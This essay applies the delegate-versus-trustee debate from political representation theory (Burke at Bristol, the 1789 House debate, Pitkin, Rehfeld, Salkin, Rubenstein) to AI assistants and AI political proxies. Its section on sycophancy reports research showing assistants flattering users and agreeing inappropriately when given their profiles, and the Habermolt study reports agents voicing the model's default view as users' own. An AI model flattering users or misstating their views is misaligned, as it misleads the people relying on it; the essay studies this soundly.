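# How AI Assistants Differ from Elected Representatives, and What Representation Theory Can Still Say About Them

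## Elected representatives, AI assistants and why they are compared

A political representative speaks and acts for other people in politics, as a member of parliament does for a district. An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers an individual user's questions. Its developer is the company that trains it and sets the rules for its behaviour. Assistants hold no office and pass no laws, but people ask them political and moral questions. This raises an old dispute about representatives again, now for assistants, over whether they should follow the opinions of the people they serve or use independent judgment.

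Suppose a user mentions to an assistant, while asking about something else, that she votes for a party that wants fewer immigrants. Later she asks whether her country should cut immigration. The assistant could say yes and give her side's best arguments. This is mirroring, or giving each user the opinion they already hold. It could instead give its default position, the stance it takes when it knows nothing about the user. Or it could lay out the evidence and let her decide. A member of parliament faces a similar choice when her district wants immigration cut and she believes a cut would do harm, but she has no good way to leave the decision to someone else when the bill comes to a vote.

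### Instructions or judgment

Political theorists call representatives delegates if they do what constituents say they want, and trustees if they act on their own judgment of what is best. Hanna Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the usual starting point, called the dispute over which they should be the mandate-independence controversy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. A mandate is the authority, and on some views the instructions, that an election gives to the winner.

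The classic argument for representatives acting as trustees comes from the speech Edmund Burke gave in 1774 to thank the voters of Bristol for electing him to the House of Commons. Henry Cruger, a merchant from New York who led the local radicals, won the city's other seat with more votes than Burke and spoke first. According to Underdown's *Bristol and Burke*, Cruger told the crowd that electors have a right to instruct their members and that he would treat their instructions as binding, and Burke then disagreed.

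In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke said that a member should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always prefer their interest to his own. He granted that the electors' will ought to prevail over the member's if government were a matter of will, but he held that it is a matter of reason and judgment. Judgment has to come after the arguments, and electors who issue instructions decide before the debate takes place and perhaps three hundred miles away from it. Burke also took Parliament to be the deliberative assembly of one nation with one interest, so if a district wants something plainly opposed to the good of the rest, its own member should be as unwilling as any other to bring it about. He concluded that instructions which a member must obey against his own conviction have no place in the constitution, and that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to his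 constituents' opinion betrays them.

Members of the first United States Congress defended Cruger's side more fully. On 15 August 1789 the House debated whether to add a right of the people "to instruct their Representatives" to what became the First Amendment. In the *Debate in House of Representatives*, reprinted by the University of Chicago Press, John Page of Virginia argued that all power belongs to the people. Every freeman would vote on the laws himself if the country were small enough, and representatives merely exercise part of that authority for him. Page concluded that refusing people the power to instruct their agents would deny them something they never gave up. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts thought it absurd to call the people sovereign but deny them control of their representatives. He also argued that the framers had built checks into the constitution because they expected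 bad government, and that instructions would be one more check.

Roger Sherman replied that instructions would make deliberation pointless, since a member need only produce his and lay them on the table. He added that a member would not need an instruction he agreed with, and that justice would require him to disregard one he disagreed with. That last claim assumes that a member should follow his own conviction, which is the point in dispute. James Madison's objections were harder to answer. He argued that a representative may know of circumstances that his constituents do not, and that the inhabitants of one district cannot speak for the whole people.

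The First Amendment as ratified contains no right to instruct representatives, but Americans had already used instructions effectively. Commonplace's *Instructions* recounts that Maryland's delegates walked out of the Continental Congress in 1776 over the motion for independence. At least four county conventions then sent instructions to their representatives, and the colony reversed its position by 1 July. But the two labels fit the historical figures loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate view most strongly with Madison, who argued against binding instructions in 1789.

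### Authorisation and accountability

Burke and Cruger disagreed about how a representative should act in office. Pitkin treated that question separately from what she called the formal side of representation, which covers how a person comes to hold the position and what the represented can do about it afterwards.

Authorisation is the process by which someone acquires the standing to act for others. Election is the familiar way, appointment is another, and some theorists defend choosing representatives by lot. On Pitkin's account, authorisation provides a standard for judging whether a representative holds the position legitimately, but not how well they behave in it. For example, after Burke's election at Bristol, the losing candidate, Matthew Brickdale, petitioned the Commons to overturn the result, alleging that many of the voters were not freemen of the city and so had no right to vote.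 Burke's views on instructions and his future conduct in Parliament had no bearing on the petition. A committee heard the case and found for Burke, and the House accepted its finding.

Accountability means having to explain oneself to others or being open to their sanctions. Pitkin mainly meant sanctions, above all the power to vote a representative out. Jane Mansbridge, a later theorist of representation, separated that meaning from the older one of giving an account. Burke's career in Bristol shows both. He told the electors that he owed them a clear explanation of his views on instructions, and he gave it. The sanction came six years later, in 1780. According to the editor's introduction to Burke's speech, he had acted against his constituents' wishes on several issues, including Irish trade, and had caused so much discontent that he could not win again. He withdrew from the poll and took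 a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. A trustee can therefore be fully accountable, since Bristol's voters could stop sending Burke to Parliament even though they could not make him obey.

### Sycophancy and the borrowed vocabulary

Burke told the voters of Bristol that they did not want a flatterer. AI assistants tend to flatter, partly because of how developers train them. Once a model can produce fluent text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters may prefer an answer because it is right or because it takes the asker's side. If agreement scores higher than correction, the result is sycophancy,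 a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites the well-known case of OpenAI withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user holds a mistaken belief, and let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that endorse the belief before training on approval. In an idealised version of the training, that share changes by

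$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the endorsing and the correcting answers, $r$ is the reward score, $\beta$ is the strength of the training and $Z$ is a positive constant. Sycophancy therefore rises if $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$ and falls if it does not, and it barely moves if the model almost never endorsed the belief to begin with. To see which case is common, the team generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers for each of a set of factual prompts and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When the team then drew several answers per prompt and kept the best-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

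So raters prefer being corrected more often than not, at least on questions of fact. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar view of raters. The team, based at Meta, used an automated grader that matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time to check how often the answer people preferred was also the more agreeable one. Agreeable answers had an edge of 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's crowdworker data and 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The edge was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a data set built to capture diverse values across five countries. Much of the edge came from cases in which the user was right. For contested moral and interpersonal claims, probably the nearest category to the immigration question, the edge was 14.7 points in Anthropic's data, 19.6 in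 Chatbot Arena and 3.3 in Community Alignment. These differences suggest that the preference for agreeable answers depends a good deal on whom developers ask and how.

The same team's test of personalisation is more relevant to a user who has revealed her politics. The team ran 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to draw undue agreement with a particular invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Because the people were invented and the messages were designed to provoke undue agreement, these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often real users meet the problem. They do show that tailoring, changing an answer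 according to who the user is or seems to be, can become mirroring without anyone intending it.

Accuracy is enough to explain what is wrong with endorsing a false belief, but it gives less help with immigration, where people who accept the same facts still disagree about what to do. The vocabulary of representation looked useful for such questions. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) described sycophancy as serving a user's short-term preferences against their long-term interests. On that description, developers choose between an assistant that mirrors expressed preferences, as a delegate would, and one that judges what is best for the user, as a trustee would. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues went on to prompt models to vote in both roles. Their trustee judges what is good for one person, whereas Burke's judged what was good for the whole nation.

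### When a difference defeats the analogy

Whether an AI assistant represents anyone depends on the theory of representation. Andrew Rehfeld, for example, identifies representation by a relevant audience's acceptance of someone as a representative. An argument by analogy does not need to settle this question. It takes a conclusion that holds in a familiar case, identifies the premises that support it there, and checks whether they also hold in the new case. If they do, the conclusion carries over. Differences between the cases matter only if they remove one of those premises. For example, representatives draw a salary and assistants do not, but this does not weaken Burke's argument.

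Page reasoned this way in 1789. An opponent of the motion had mentioned that most English members refused to be bound by instructions. Page answered that England was a monarchy that had replaced the Stuarts with the Hanoverians, and nobody could tell what binding instructions would have done during such a change. The English had reason to reject the doctrine because they had a throne to protect, but the United States had none, so the English example gave Congress no guidance.

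The test needs some care. A conclusion may rest on several independent arguments, and a difference can undermine one without affecting the others. Voters can now watch a debate from three hundred miles away, which weakens Burke's complaint about distance but not his premise about the national interest. A difference may also provide a new reason against a conclusion without weakening the original reasons for it. That still fits the test if the conclusion is about what someone should do all things considered, because such a conclusion rests partly on the premise that nothing outweighs the reasons for it. The comparison must also be with actual representatives. Before Bristol, for example, Burke was an elected member for Wendover, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and did as he wished.

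Four differences seem most likely to remove an important premise of representation theory. The first is that nobody elected the assistant. Page and Gerry argued for instructions on the grounds that the people had lent their representatives power, and it is unclear what users have lent an assistant. The second is that an assistant has no bounded constituency, meaning a defined group of people whom it represents. Burke could contrast Bristol with the nation because Bristol was one part of it, but the same assistant answers users from opposing parties and different countries within the same minute.

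Another difference is publicity, which means that anyone can inspect and challenge statements and the reasons for them. Burke explained himself to a crowd that had just heard a colleague say the opposite, while the user who asks about immigration gets her answer alone. The last difference is that assistants make no binding decisions, which people must obey whether or not they agree. Madison asked in 1789 whether a representative's vote would count any less if he had ignored his instructions, and Gerry conceded that it would still bind the community. When an assistant disagrees with its user, she can still keep her opinion and vote on it, unless the assistant has persuaded her to change her mind.

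## Whether answering a user counts as representing them

Assistants can be compared to representatives whether or not they represent their users, but the comparison needs less argument if they do. If answering a person's question counted as representing her, an assistant would owe her whatever representatives owe their constituents, and the debate over whether representatives should act as delegates or trustees would apply to it directly.

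The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven components that appear in almost any account of political representation. The table applies them to a member of parliament speaking in a debate on immigration, and to an assistant answering the user who votes for a party that wants fewer immigrants.

| Component | Member of parliament | Assistant answering one user |
|---|---|---|
| Who represents | The member | The assistant, or the developer behind it |
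| Whom they represent | Residents of the district | The user, if anyone |
| What they represent | Residents' opinions or interests | Her opinion, if the assistant knows and uses it |
| Main activity | Speaking and voting for the district | Explaining, arguing, recommending |
| Setting | The chamber | A private conversation |
| Audience | Other members, the press, the public | Nobody except the user |
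| Omissions | Views the member does not voice | Views and evidence missing from the answer |

One can fill six of the rows for the assistant, though some only by stretching. The audience row is the difficult one. Pitkin's simplest definition of representing is making someone present again, but the user is already present in the conversation and does not need anyone to make her so.

Michael Saward's account of representation as the making of claims seems to leave room for a user to be both the audience and the person represented. A candidate who tells a rally that she speaks for working families is offering to represent them, and the families in the crowd can accept or reject the offer. But the candidate is offering to stand for them in parliament, where they will not be present. An assistant that tells a user what people with her values usually think about immigration is not offering to stand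 for her in a place where she is absent.

An answer may still represent someone other than the user. Suppose a user asks what farmers think of a higher fuel tax and relies on the reply. Wendy Salkin studies informal representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group although nobody elected or formally selected them. On her account, one way an audience can confer that status is by relying on someone's testimony about what the group wants. By that test, the assistant could be representing farmers to the user. The test may be too broad, since it seems to make pollsters and encyclopaedias representatives too. But misdescribing a group's views can do harm whether or not it counts as representation. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) reviews research in which language models predicted the opinions of majority groups better than those of minorities and sometimes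 caricatured the groups.

### Rehfeld's audience test

Under Andrew Rehfeld's 2006 theory, whether someone counts as a representative depends only on whether the relevant audience accepts them as one, by whatever rules it has. Which audience is relevant depends on what the representative is there to do. For example, Libyans could not choose their government in a competitive election under Muammar Gaddafi. On Rehfeld's theory, the delegate Libya sent to the United Nations still represented the country, because the other members accepted whomever the Libyan government sent.

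If fair elections are part of the definition of a representative, this delegate was not one. That is awkward, because the obvious complaint about him is that he spoke for Libyans without their consent, which makes sense only if he did speak for them. Rehfeld's theory avoids the problem. On his theory, whether someone is a representative depends on whether an audience accepts them as one, and whether they are legitimate depends on whether the audience's rules are good. This means that bad rules can make someone a representative. Salkin accepts a similar consequence, since on her account an audience can treat people as representing a group without those people knowing it.

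The separation lets us ask whether an assistant represents a user before we ask what could give it the right to do so. The second question also arises for self-appointed human representatives.

### A view on a tax, a letter and a vote

Suppose a user asks whether her country should raise the fuel tax, and the assistant replies that it should. Nobody else receives the reply or counts it as her opinion, and if she repeats it to a friend, she speaks for herself. The assistant may have influenced her, as a newspaper might. If it has misjudged her interests, it has advised her badly, but it has not misrepresented her to anyone.

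This holds even for advice on how to vote. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's voting recommendations for Germans with those of an expert model. The language model was much more likely to recommend the far-right AfD, and it hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke or the BSW, which split from Die Linke. If many people followed such advice, it could matter a great deal in an election, but it would affect the count only through the ballots they cast themselves.

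The user asks the assistant to write to her legislator against the tax, reads the draft, changes a sentence and signs it. The legislator is an outside audience, but he rightly takes the words as hers because she has adopted them. A secretary who drafts an employer's letters does not represent the employer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts lobbyists, who have sometimes written legislation word for word, among the unelected actors who represent others. On Rehfeld's test, lobbyists are representatives because legislators know they speak for clients, and drafting alone would not be enough.

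The case is harder if she tells the assistant to write to her legislator whenever a tax bill comes up and never reads the letters it sends in her name. All seven components are then present, since the assistant advocates her opinion to an audience in her absence. But the legislator thinks he is hearing from his constituent and accepts nobody as her representative, so under Rehfeld's test the assistant does not represent her. The test may be missing a case of representation, but the letters seem closer to impersonation with her permission. The legislator would probably give them less weight if he knew how they were written, which suggests that his rules for constituents' letters do not cover them.

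Representation clearly begins when the assistant takes the user's place in a procedure that counts its contribution as hers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contains a proposal for AI agents that know their users' preferences to attend local government proceedings for people who lack the time. In a more modest version, the agents would only notify people when an issue concerns them. Only the first version involves representation in this sense, because an agent that speaks at the hearing needs the council to accept that it speaks for the user, while someone who gets a notification still has to act for herself.

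Jarrett, Pîslar and Bakker (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give a formal standard for representing someone well in a group decision. A proxy represents a member if the group's decision mechanism yields the same outcome with the proxy as it would have with the member. This is more demanding than being a delegate, since a delegate follows what constituents have said, whereas the proxy must reproduce what the member would have done, including any change of mind during the discussion. But one vote seldom changes the result in a large group, so a proxy could vote wrongly and still meet the standard, read literally.

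### Habermolt

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, built a public website to see what happens when AI agents deliberate for real people. A user's agent interviews her and keeps a written memory of her views. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those on which it judges it knows enough about her, and writes an opinion on her behalf. It can do this without her knowing. Agents can also propose a group statement, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the proposals in pairs, then picks the winner. Users can edit anything their agent has produced, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them. By the May 2026 report, the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

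By Rehfeld's test these agents are representatives, because under the site's rules an agent's opinion and ranking count as its user's, and the other participants have joined on those terms. Whether they are faithful representatives is less clear. The team measured how alike the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means most alike. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were about as alike, at 0.747, and longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive.

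This suggests that the model's usual view of a topic was partly displacing the user's. The evidence is indirect, since similar opinions can be accurate if the users do agree. The sample was also small, at 33 people, all of whom had chosen to be interviewed. Still, an agent that fills gaps in its knowledge of a user with its default position raises a familiar worry about trustees in a new form, because nobody asked for its judgment and other participants will read that judgment as the user's own.

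Combining the opinions caused further losses. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one group statement, using ten deliberations and two AI models as judges. The site's own procedure gave the statements that best matched the agents' opinions, but the judges rated them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues say the agents did not recognise these specific statements as their own, but only one judge's verdicts support this. That judge preferred the specific statements to a plain baseline in 26 per cent of its clear verdicts, while the other preferred them in 87 per cent.

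The most troubling figure is that, of 91 users whose agents the site hosted and who had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Pitkin thought that a representative must act so that the person represented, who is capable of judgment, does not object to what is done in her name. The silence of the other 83 users would meet that condition if they had looked at the opinions and approved, but it is weak evidence of approval if most of them never looked. Users who do correct their agents also face a gap in the design, because a correction to the memory affects only what the agent writes in future. Opinions already submitted elsewhere keep the old error until the user finds and changes each one.

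### Agents in a budget discussion

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested agents under tighter control in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They began with 1,000 simulated deliberations in which agents spoke for invented people and drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. The task was too easy, because the agents agreed in the earliest possible round every time. The team therefore had them divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another.

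In 5,947 deliberations of this kind, the team randomly varied the instructions that the invented people gave their agents. It measured each person's influence as

$$100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i - g_i|$$

where $p_i$ is the percentage that the person wanted for priority $i$ and $g_i$ is the percentage in the group's final budget. A score of 100 means the group adopted that person's budget exactly. People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferred numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and so did agents that ran on Claude Opus 5, while those on Mistral Large had the least of the five models. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference.

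Talkative and stubborn people also do well in human meetings, but the others can see how they behave. A user need only write her assistant an instruction that the others do not see. Once users learned which instructions worked, those who wrote the best ones or could pay for the strongest model would have the advantage.

The team then recruited 746 Americans, who each went through three processes in random order, with a different AI safety topic for each. In one they joined a discussion with four AI agents, in another an agent interviewed them and took their place, and in the third a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single model and direct discussion,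 which fits their separate satisfaction questionnaire, but on the ten-point scale agents closed only about half of it. Ratings of procedural fairness did not differ significantly between sending an agent and taking part.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but some complained of having no agency after the short interview, and one felt that the agent "was steamrolled". The discussion partners were always AI agents, so the experiment could not show how people would compare a proxy with a meeting of their neighbours. When the team asked about discussion with other people, participants were evenly split.

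### Personal voting proxies

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes much further and proposes that every citizen have an AI agent as a political delegate. The agents would process each bill and vote on it according to their owners' preferences, which Lavi presents as a return to direct democracy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes steps towards something similar. A proxy might first advise its owner on ballot questions, later stop consulting her when her past behaviour makes her position clear, and then vote on her behalf. The most speculative step is a legislature of millions of proxies that debate and vote, calling on their owners for the issues the owners care about most.

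A personal AI proxy is attractive because elections convey very little about what people want. Voters choose among a few candidates, who then have to guess at everything the campaign did not cover. People who are always in the minority in their district may never get a representative who shares their views, and a proxy would give them one. Whether the proxy would know those views can be tested. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in 2022. He trained models on half the participants and predicted the choices of the others from profiles that included age, education and political leaning. The best model was right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All the models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives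 or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer one that had interviewed each person might do much better. The pattern of errors matters as well as the average. Random errors in about a quarter of cases may roughly cancel out over a large population, but a proxy that is wrong more often about conservatives and people without degrees reduces their influence in a vote that appears to count everyone equally.

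*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes a related objection to replacing votes with AI processes. It argues that counting votes, however crude, makes people's equality concrete and visible. Lavi's scheme avoids part of this objection because it keeps one vote per citizen, but citizens could no longer easily check whether each vote came from the person named on it. The objection applies more strongly to schemes in which proxies bargain before voting, as the budget experiment shows.

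### Whether delegating defeats the purpose of taking part

Better models could answer complaints about the accuracy of political proxies, but the main objection would remain even if proxies made no mistakes. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes two purposes of civic life, collecting people's preferences into decisions and forming citizens who can govern themselves. Citizens learn to govern themselves by weighing interests other than their own and sharing responsibility for the result with the people it affects. If a proxy does this for a citizen, she doesn't learn to do it, however accurately the proxy reports her preferences. Alexis de Tocqueville defended juries on these grounds. He thought that judges were faster and made fewer legal errors, but that serving on a jury taught people to take responsibility for their own actions.

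The AI Frontiers excerpt is hopeful about proxies, but it also gives a reason to doubt that a user always has a preference for a proxy to report. People form political preferences through education, discussion and debate. If a user has never discussed the fuel tax, a proxy that votes on it for her may be supplying a preference she does not have, and she may come to adopt it as her own.

Defenders of proxies can reply that almost nobody takes part in most public decisions now. A user whose agent attends a council hearing on a weekday afternoon usually gives up nothing, because she would not have gone. Representative democracy already relieves people of most of the work of governing, and Cosmos Institute concedes that democratic institutions do little to form citizens. The objection is therefore strongest where proxies would replace something people do, such as voting or jury service. Cosmos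 Institute answers with the untested prediction that efficient ways of collecting preferences would entrench the present arrangement just when societies could be reconsidering it.

The budget experiment gives some evidence about individuals. People changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after discussing them directly and by 13.9 after sending an agent. The difference is significant but small. Some of the change in both groups probably came from people answering a little differently the second time, and the experiment had no control group to measure this. A short-term change in a budget is also very different from the habits Tocqueville had in mind.

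Another result from the experiment fits the objection better. Anthis and colleagues checked whether people preferred direct discussion because their agents had misstated their views, but how accurately participants thought their agents had represented them explained virtually none of the gap in satisfaction. Participants seem to have valued something about taking part that an accurate agent did not provide, though it may only have been the enjoyment of arguing. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that developers should build for that preference, with systems that help people deliberate and leave the decisions to them.

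## Authorisation: nobody elected the assistant

A user who sends an AI agent to a council hearing has at least decided to send it, but someone who asks an assistant whether her country should cut immigration has made no such decision. The answer she gets depends partly on rules the developer wrote for all its users, and nobody voted for the developer. How much this matters depends on what an election gives a representative and whether an assistant needs the same thing.

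### What an election confers

In 1774 some of Bristol's electors voted for Matthew Brickdale instead of Burke. Once the House of Commons had rejected Brickdale's petition against the result, Burke could vote on laws that bound his opponents as well as his supporters. An elected member has the authority to decide for people who voted against him, whereas a lawyer acts only for clients who hire her.

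That standing would be hard to justify if it were permanent. The political theorist Bernard Manin, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made regular elections the first of four principles of representative government. Regular elections give the losers a date on which they can try again. The losers also need a reason to accept the result in the meantime, usually that the procedure counted their votes equally with everybody else's. Bristol met this condition badly, since most of its inhabitants had no vote.

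An election does not settle how the winner should use the position. Another of Manin's principles is that those who govern keep some independence from the voters' wishes, and Burke and Cruger disagreed about how much. People also do not need to be elected to hold and share political opinions. Few people think a newspaper columnist oversteps by arguing for less immigration. Elections matter because governments make decisions that people must obey even if they disagree. Not being elected therefore counts against an assistant only if the assistant or its developer does something that requires authority over people who disagree.

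### Accepting the terms of use

A user who accepts an app's terms agrees only for herself. The agreement usually has no end date, though she can stop using the app whenever she likes, and nobody counts her acceptance against other people's refusals. A person who rejects the terms can't use the service, but the refusal doesn't change the terms for those who accept them. The agreement mostly covers payment, privacy and liability, so she could probably read all of it without learning how the assistant will answer a question about immigration.

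A user's consent can still authorise some things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Salkin describes authorisation as a conscious, if not always intentional, grant of discretionary power. A user who tells an assistant to draft a letter makes such a grant, because she knows that she is handing over a task and leaving some of the details to the assistant. She passes on authority over her own affairs, so her permission covers nothing beyond them. If she asks for an opinion on the fuel tax, the assistant does not wrong her by giving one. But she has no authority over what the developer's other users hear about the tax, so her consent cannot authorise what the assistant tells them.

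Perhaps the choices of many users could together authorise an assistant. Laura Montanaro's *Self-Authorized Representatives* (2008) lists book sales, media attention and membership among the ways the public can authorise, after the fact, someone who has claimed to speak for others. On that model, a large number of subscribers would count in an assistant's favour. But people choose assistants because they write good code or come free with a phone, so popularity shows little about whether users accept an assistant's default position on immigration. Sales also measure spending rather than the number of people who approve. And the buyers may not be the people being represented. The singer Bono says that he represents Africans who have no voice, but most people who buy his records live elsewhere.

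Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the example of social media to argue that good performance does not amount to authorisation. Platforms made it far easier for people to speak and organise, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should control the conditions of online speech. But Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that the power is rightful, and people can believe this for poor reasons. Abiri cites research in which Chinese respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it took legal form, without any guarantee of rights or independent courts. Users could likewise come to accept a developer's rules because the rules look orderly.

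### Assistants chosen by an employer or a school

When a company builds an assistant into its office software, the company agrees to the terms, and its employees may have accepted nothing. Suppose an employee works for a haulage firm that wants a lower fuel tax. Because she agreed to work under the firm's direction, it can tell her which assistant to use for her reports and have the assistant explain the expenses policy as the firm sees it. It has no such authority over her politics. If it instructed the assistant to argue against the fuel tax whenever an employee asked about it, it would be using its control over her working tools to campaign, and she could not easily switch to another assistant at work. The firm's permission doesn't authorise the developer's default position on the tax either.

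Pupils in state schools have less choice of assistant than almost anyone, but their school may answer to an elected council or ministry. In that case, the decision to install the assistant traces back indirectly to a vote in which citizens counted equally. In that formal sense the pupil's assistant has more authorisation than one an adult picked from an app store. Voters gave the school authority to teach, though, and many school systems expect teachers to explain contested political questions without campaigning on them. The school cannot pass on more authority than it has, so its assistant should work under the same limits as its teachers. A pupil who asks about immigration should get the arguments and the evidence, even if the same model would offer an opinion to an adult at home.

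### Spokespeople whom nobody elected

Someone could object that requiring an election is too strict. Tarana Burke, the leader of the Me Too movement, speaks for survivors of sexual assault and harassment. Aalayah Eastmond, a former student at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida, spoke to Congress about gun violence in 2019 on behalf of a generation of American students. Many people accept them as spokespeople, though nobody elected either of them.

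Montanaro defends self-appointed representatives because elections leave people out. A state's policies affect people beyond its borders, as rich countries' emissions affect poor Africans who cannot vote there, and electoral districts reflect only some of what voters care about. Some elected politicians try to represent people outside their districts. Barney Frank, a congressman from Massachusetts, saw himself as a representative of gay and lesbian citizens throughout the United States, but his own district could have voted him out if it had disapproved. No voters have that power over Bono, who is self-appointed. Montanaro would judge him by whether he responds to the people he claims to speak for and includes those whom a decision affects. Montanaro's book *Who Elected Oxfam?*, which takes its title from a question *The Economist* asked in 2000, argues that self-appointed representatives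 can represent people democratically but do not always do so.

A developer would fall under these criteria if it told a parliament, on the strength of its chat records, that its users wanted lighter regulation. It would have to show that users could contest the claim and that it had not ignored others whom the regulation affects. But Montanaro's account covers actors who claim to represent a group and try to influence governments, as distinct from organisations that only deliver services. An assistant that explains the fuel tax to its user is delivering a service. The defence of Bono is that he gives a hearing to people who would otherwise have none, which an assistant does not do by offering a user its own view. Would-be migrants have a stake in the immigration policy of the user's country and no vote on it. That is a good reason for the assistant to include their interests in its answer,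 as any fair-minded adviser would, but it does not make the assistant their spokesperson.

Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, pays more attention to the harm informal representatives can do. In 1895 Booker T. Washington told a mixed audience in Atlanta that the wisest Black Americans thought agitating for social equality was folly, and he pledged their patience to white Southerners. Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, had introduced him as a representative of his people, and two presidents later sought his advice on race relations. Even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his most enduring critics, called him the recognised spokesman of ten million people. On Salkin's account, Washington's audiences made him a representative of Black Americans, since his own intention to speak for them was not enough. He could therefore make concessions for millions of people who had never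 authorised him to do so.

Salkin thinks people like Washington may still speak for a group, because oppressed groups often have little say in legislatures and may need such spokespeople. She argues that these spokespeople take on two sets of duties. Duties of democracy within concern how they treat the group, and include consulting it, being open with it, welcoming criticism and tolerating dissent. Duties of justice without concern what they say and do on the group's behalf in front of others. If the two conflict, democracy within comes first unless there is a special justification. The duties arise because the group is vulnerable and the spokesperson's power is largely unchecked. The duties can change if the group informally authorises its spokesperson, as Black residents of Montgomery did with Martin Luther King during the bus boycott.

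Suppose a user asks an assistant what asylum seekers in her country want, and relies on the reply. The assistant cannot consult anyone during the conversation, but its developer could ask asylum seekers' organisations to check how it describes them, publish their objections and correct the errors. The assistant could also report disagreement within the group. Salkin argues that audiences have duties too. They should treat someone as speaking for a group only if it is reasonable to think that the person is willing and knows enough, that the group has authorised the person or would do so, and that any presumption against the arrangement has been answered. A well-informed assistant might pass on knowledge, but nobody has asked the asylum seekers to authorise it. The user should therefore treat the reply as a report that could be wrong, not as a statement made on their behalf. Salkin's duties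 do not apply when no group is involved, such as when the user asks only whether the fuel tax is a good idea.

### Judging power instead of representation

A developer could sidestep both accounts by replying that it never claimed to represent anyone. Aid organisations often give the same reply, and Rubenstein's *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014) explains why it should not end the matter. One of her cases is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010. It requires companies to show that their minerals did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or, if they did, that they did not contribute to the conflict there. Two advocacy organisations, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped write it. Academics and activists in both countries had predicted that mining companies would leave Congo and put tens of thousands of miners out of work. Rubenstein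 thinks this largely happened, though ENOUGH disagrees. If a critic says the two organisations represented the miners badly, the organisations can answer that they were only offering expert advice on American legislation.

Rubenstein gives several reasons for not arguing about whether aid organisations are good representatives. People cannot agree on when representation is taking place. If it depends on what the organisation says about itself, any organisation can escape the standard by denying that it represents people. If it depends on what the audience believes, as Rehfeld holds, the organisation has no say in which standard applies to it. Much advocacy also isn't representation, such as giving local groups information or changing the subject of a debate. And aid organisations are often second-best representatives, since the people they affect cannot sanction them and they may understand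 local conditions poorly. Trying to represent people as well as possible can then be the wrong aim, and they should often step back and support others who are better placed to speak.

Rubenstein proposes asking instead whether they misuse their power. She calls this power quasi-governmental, meaning the power to shape what coercive institutions do, either directly or by influencing public opinion. Developers of popular assistants plausibly have some of this power through public opinion, though how much depends on how far assistants change people's minds.

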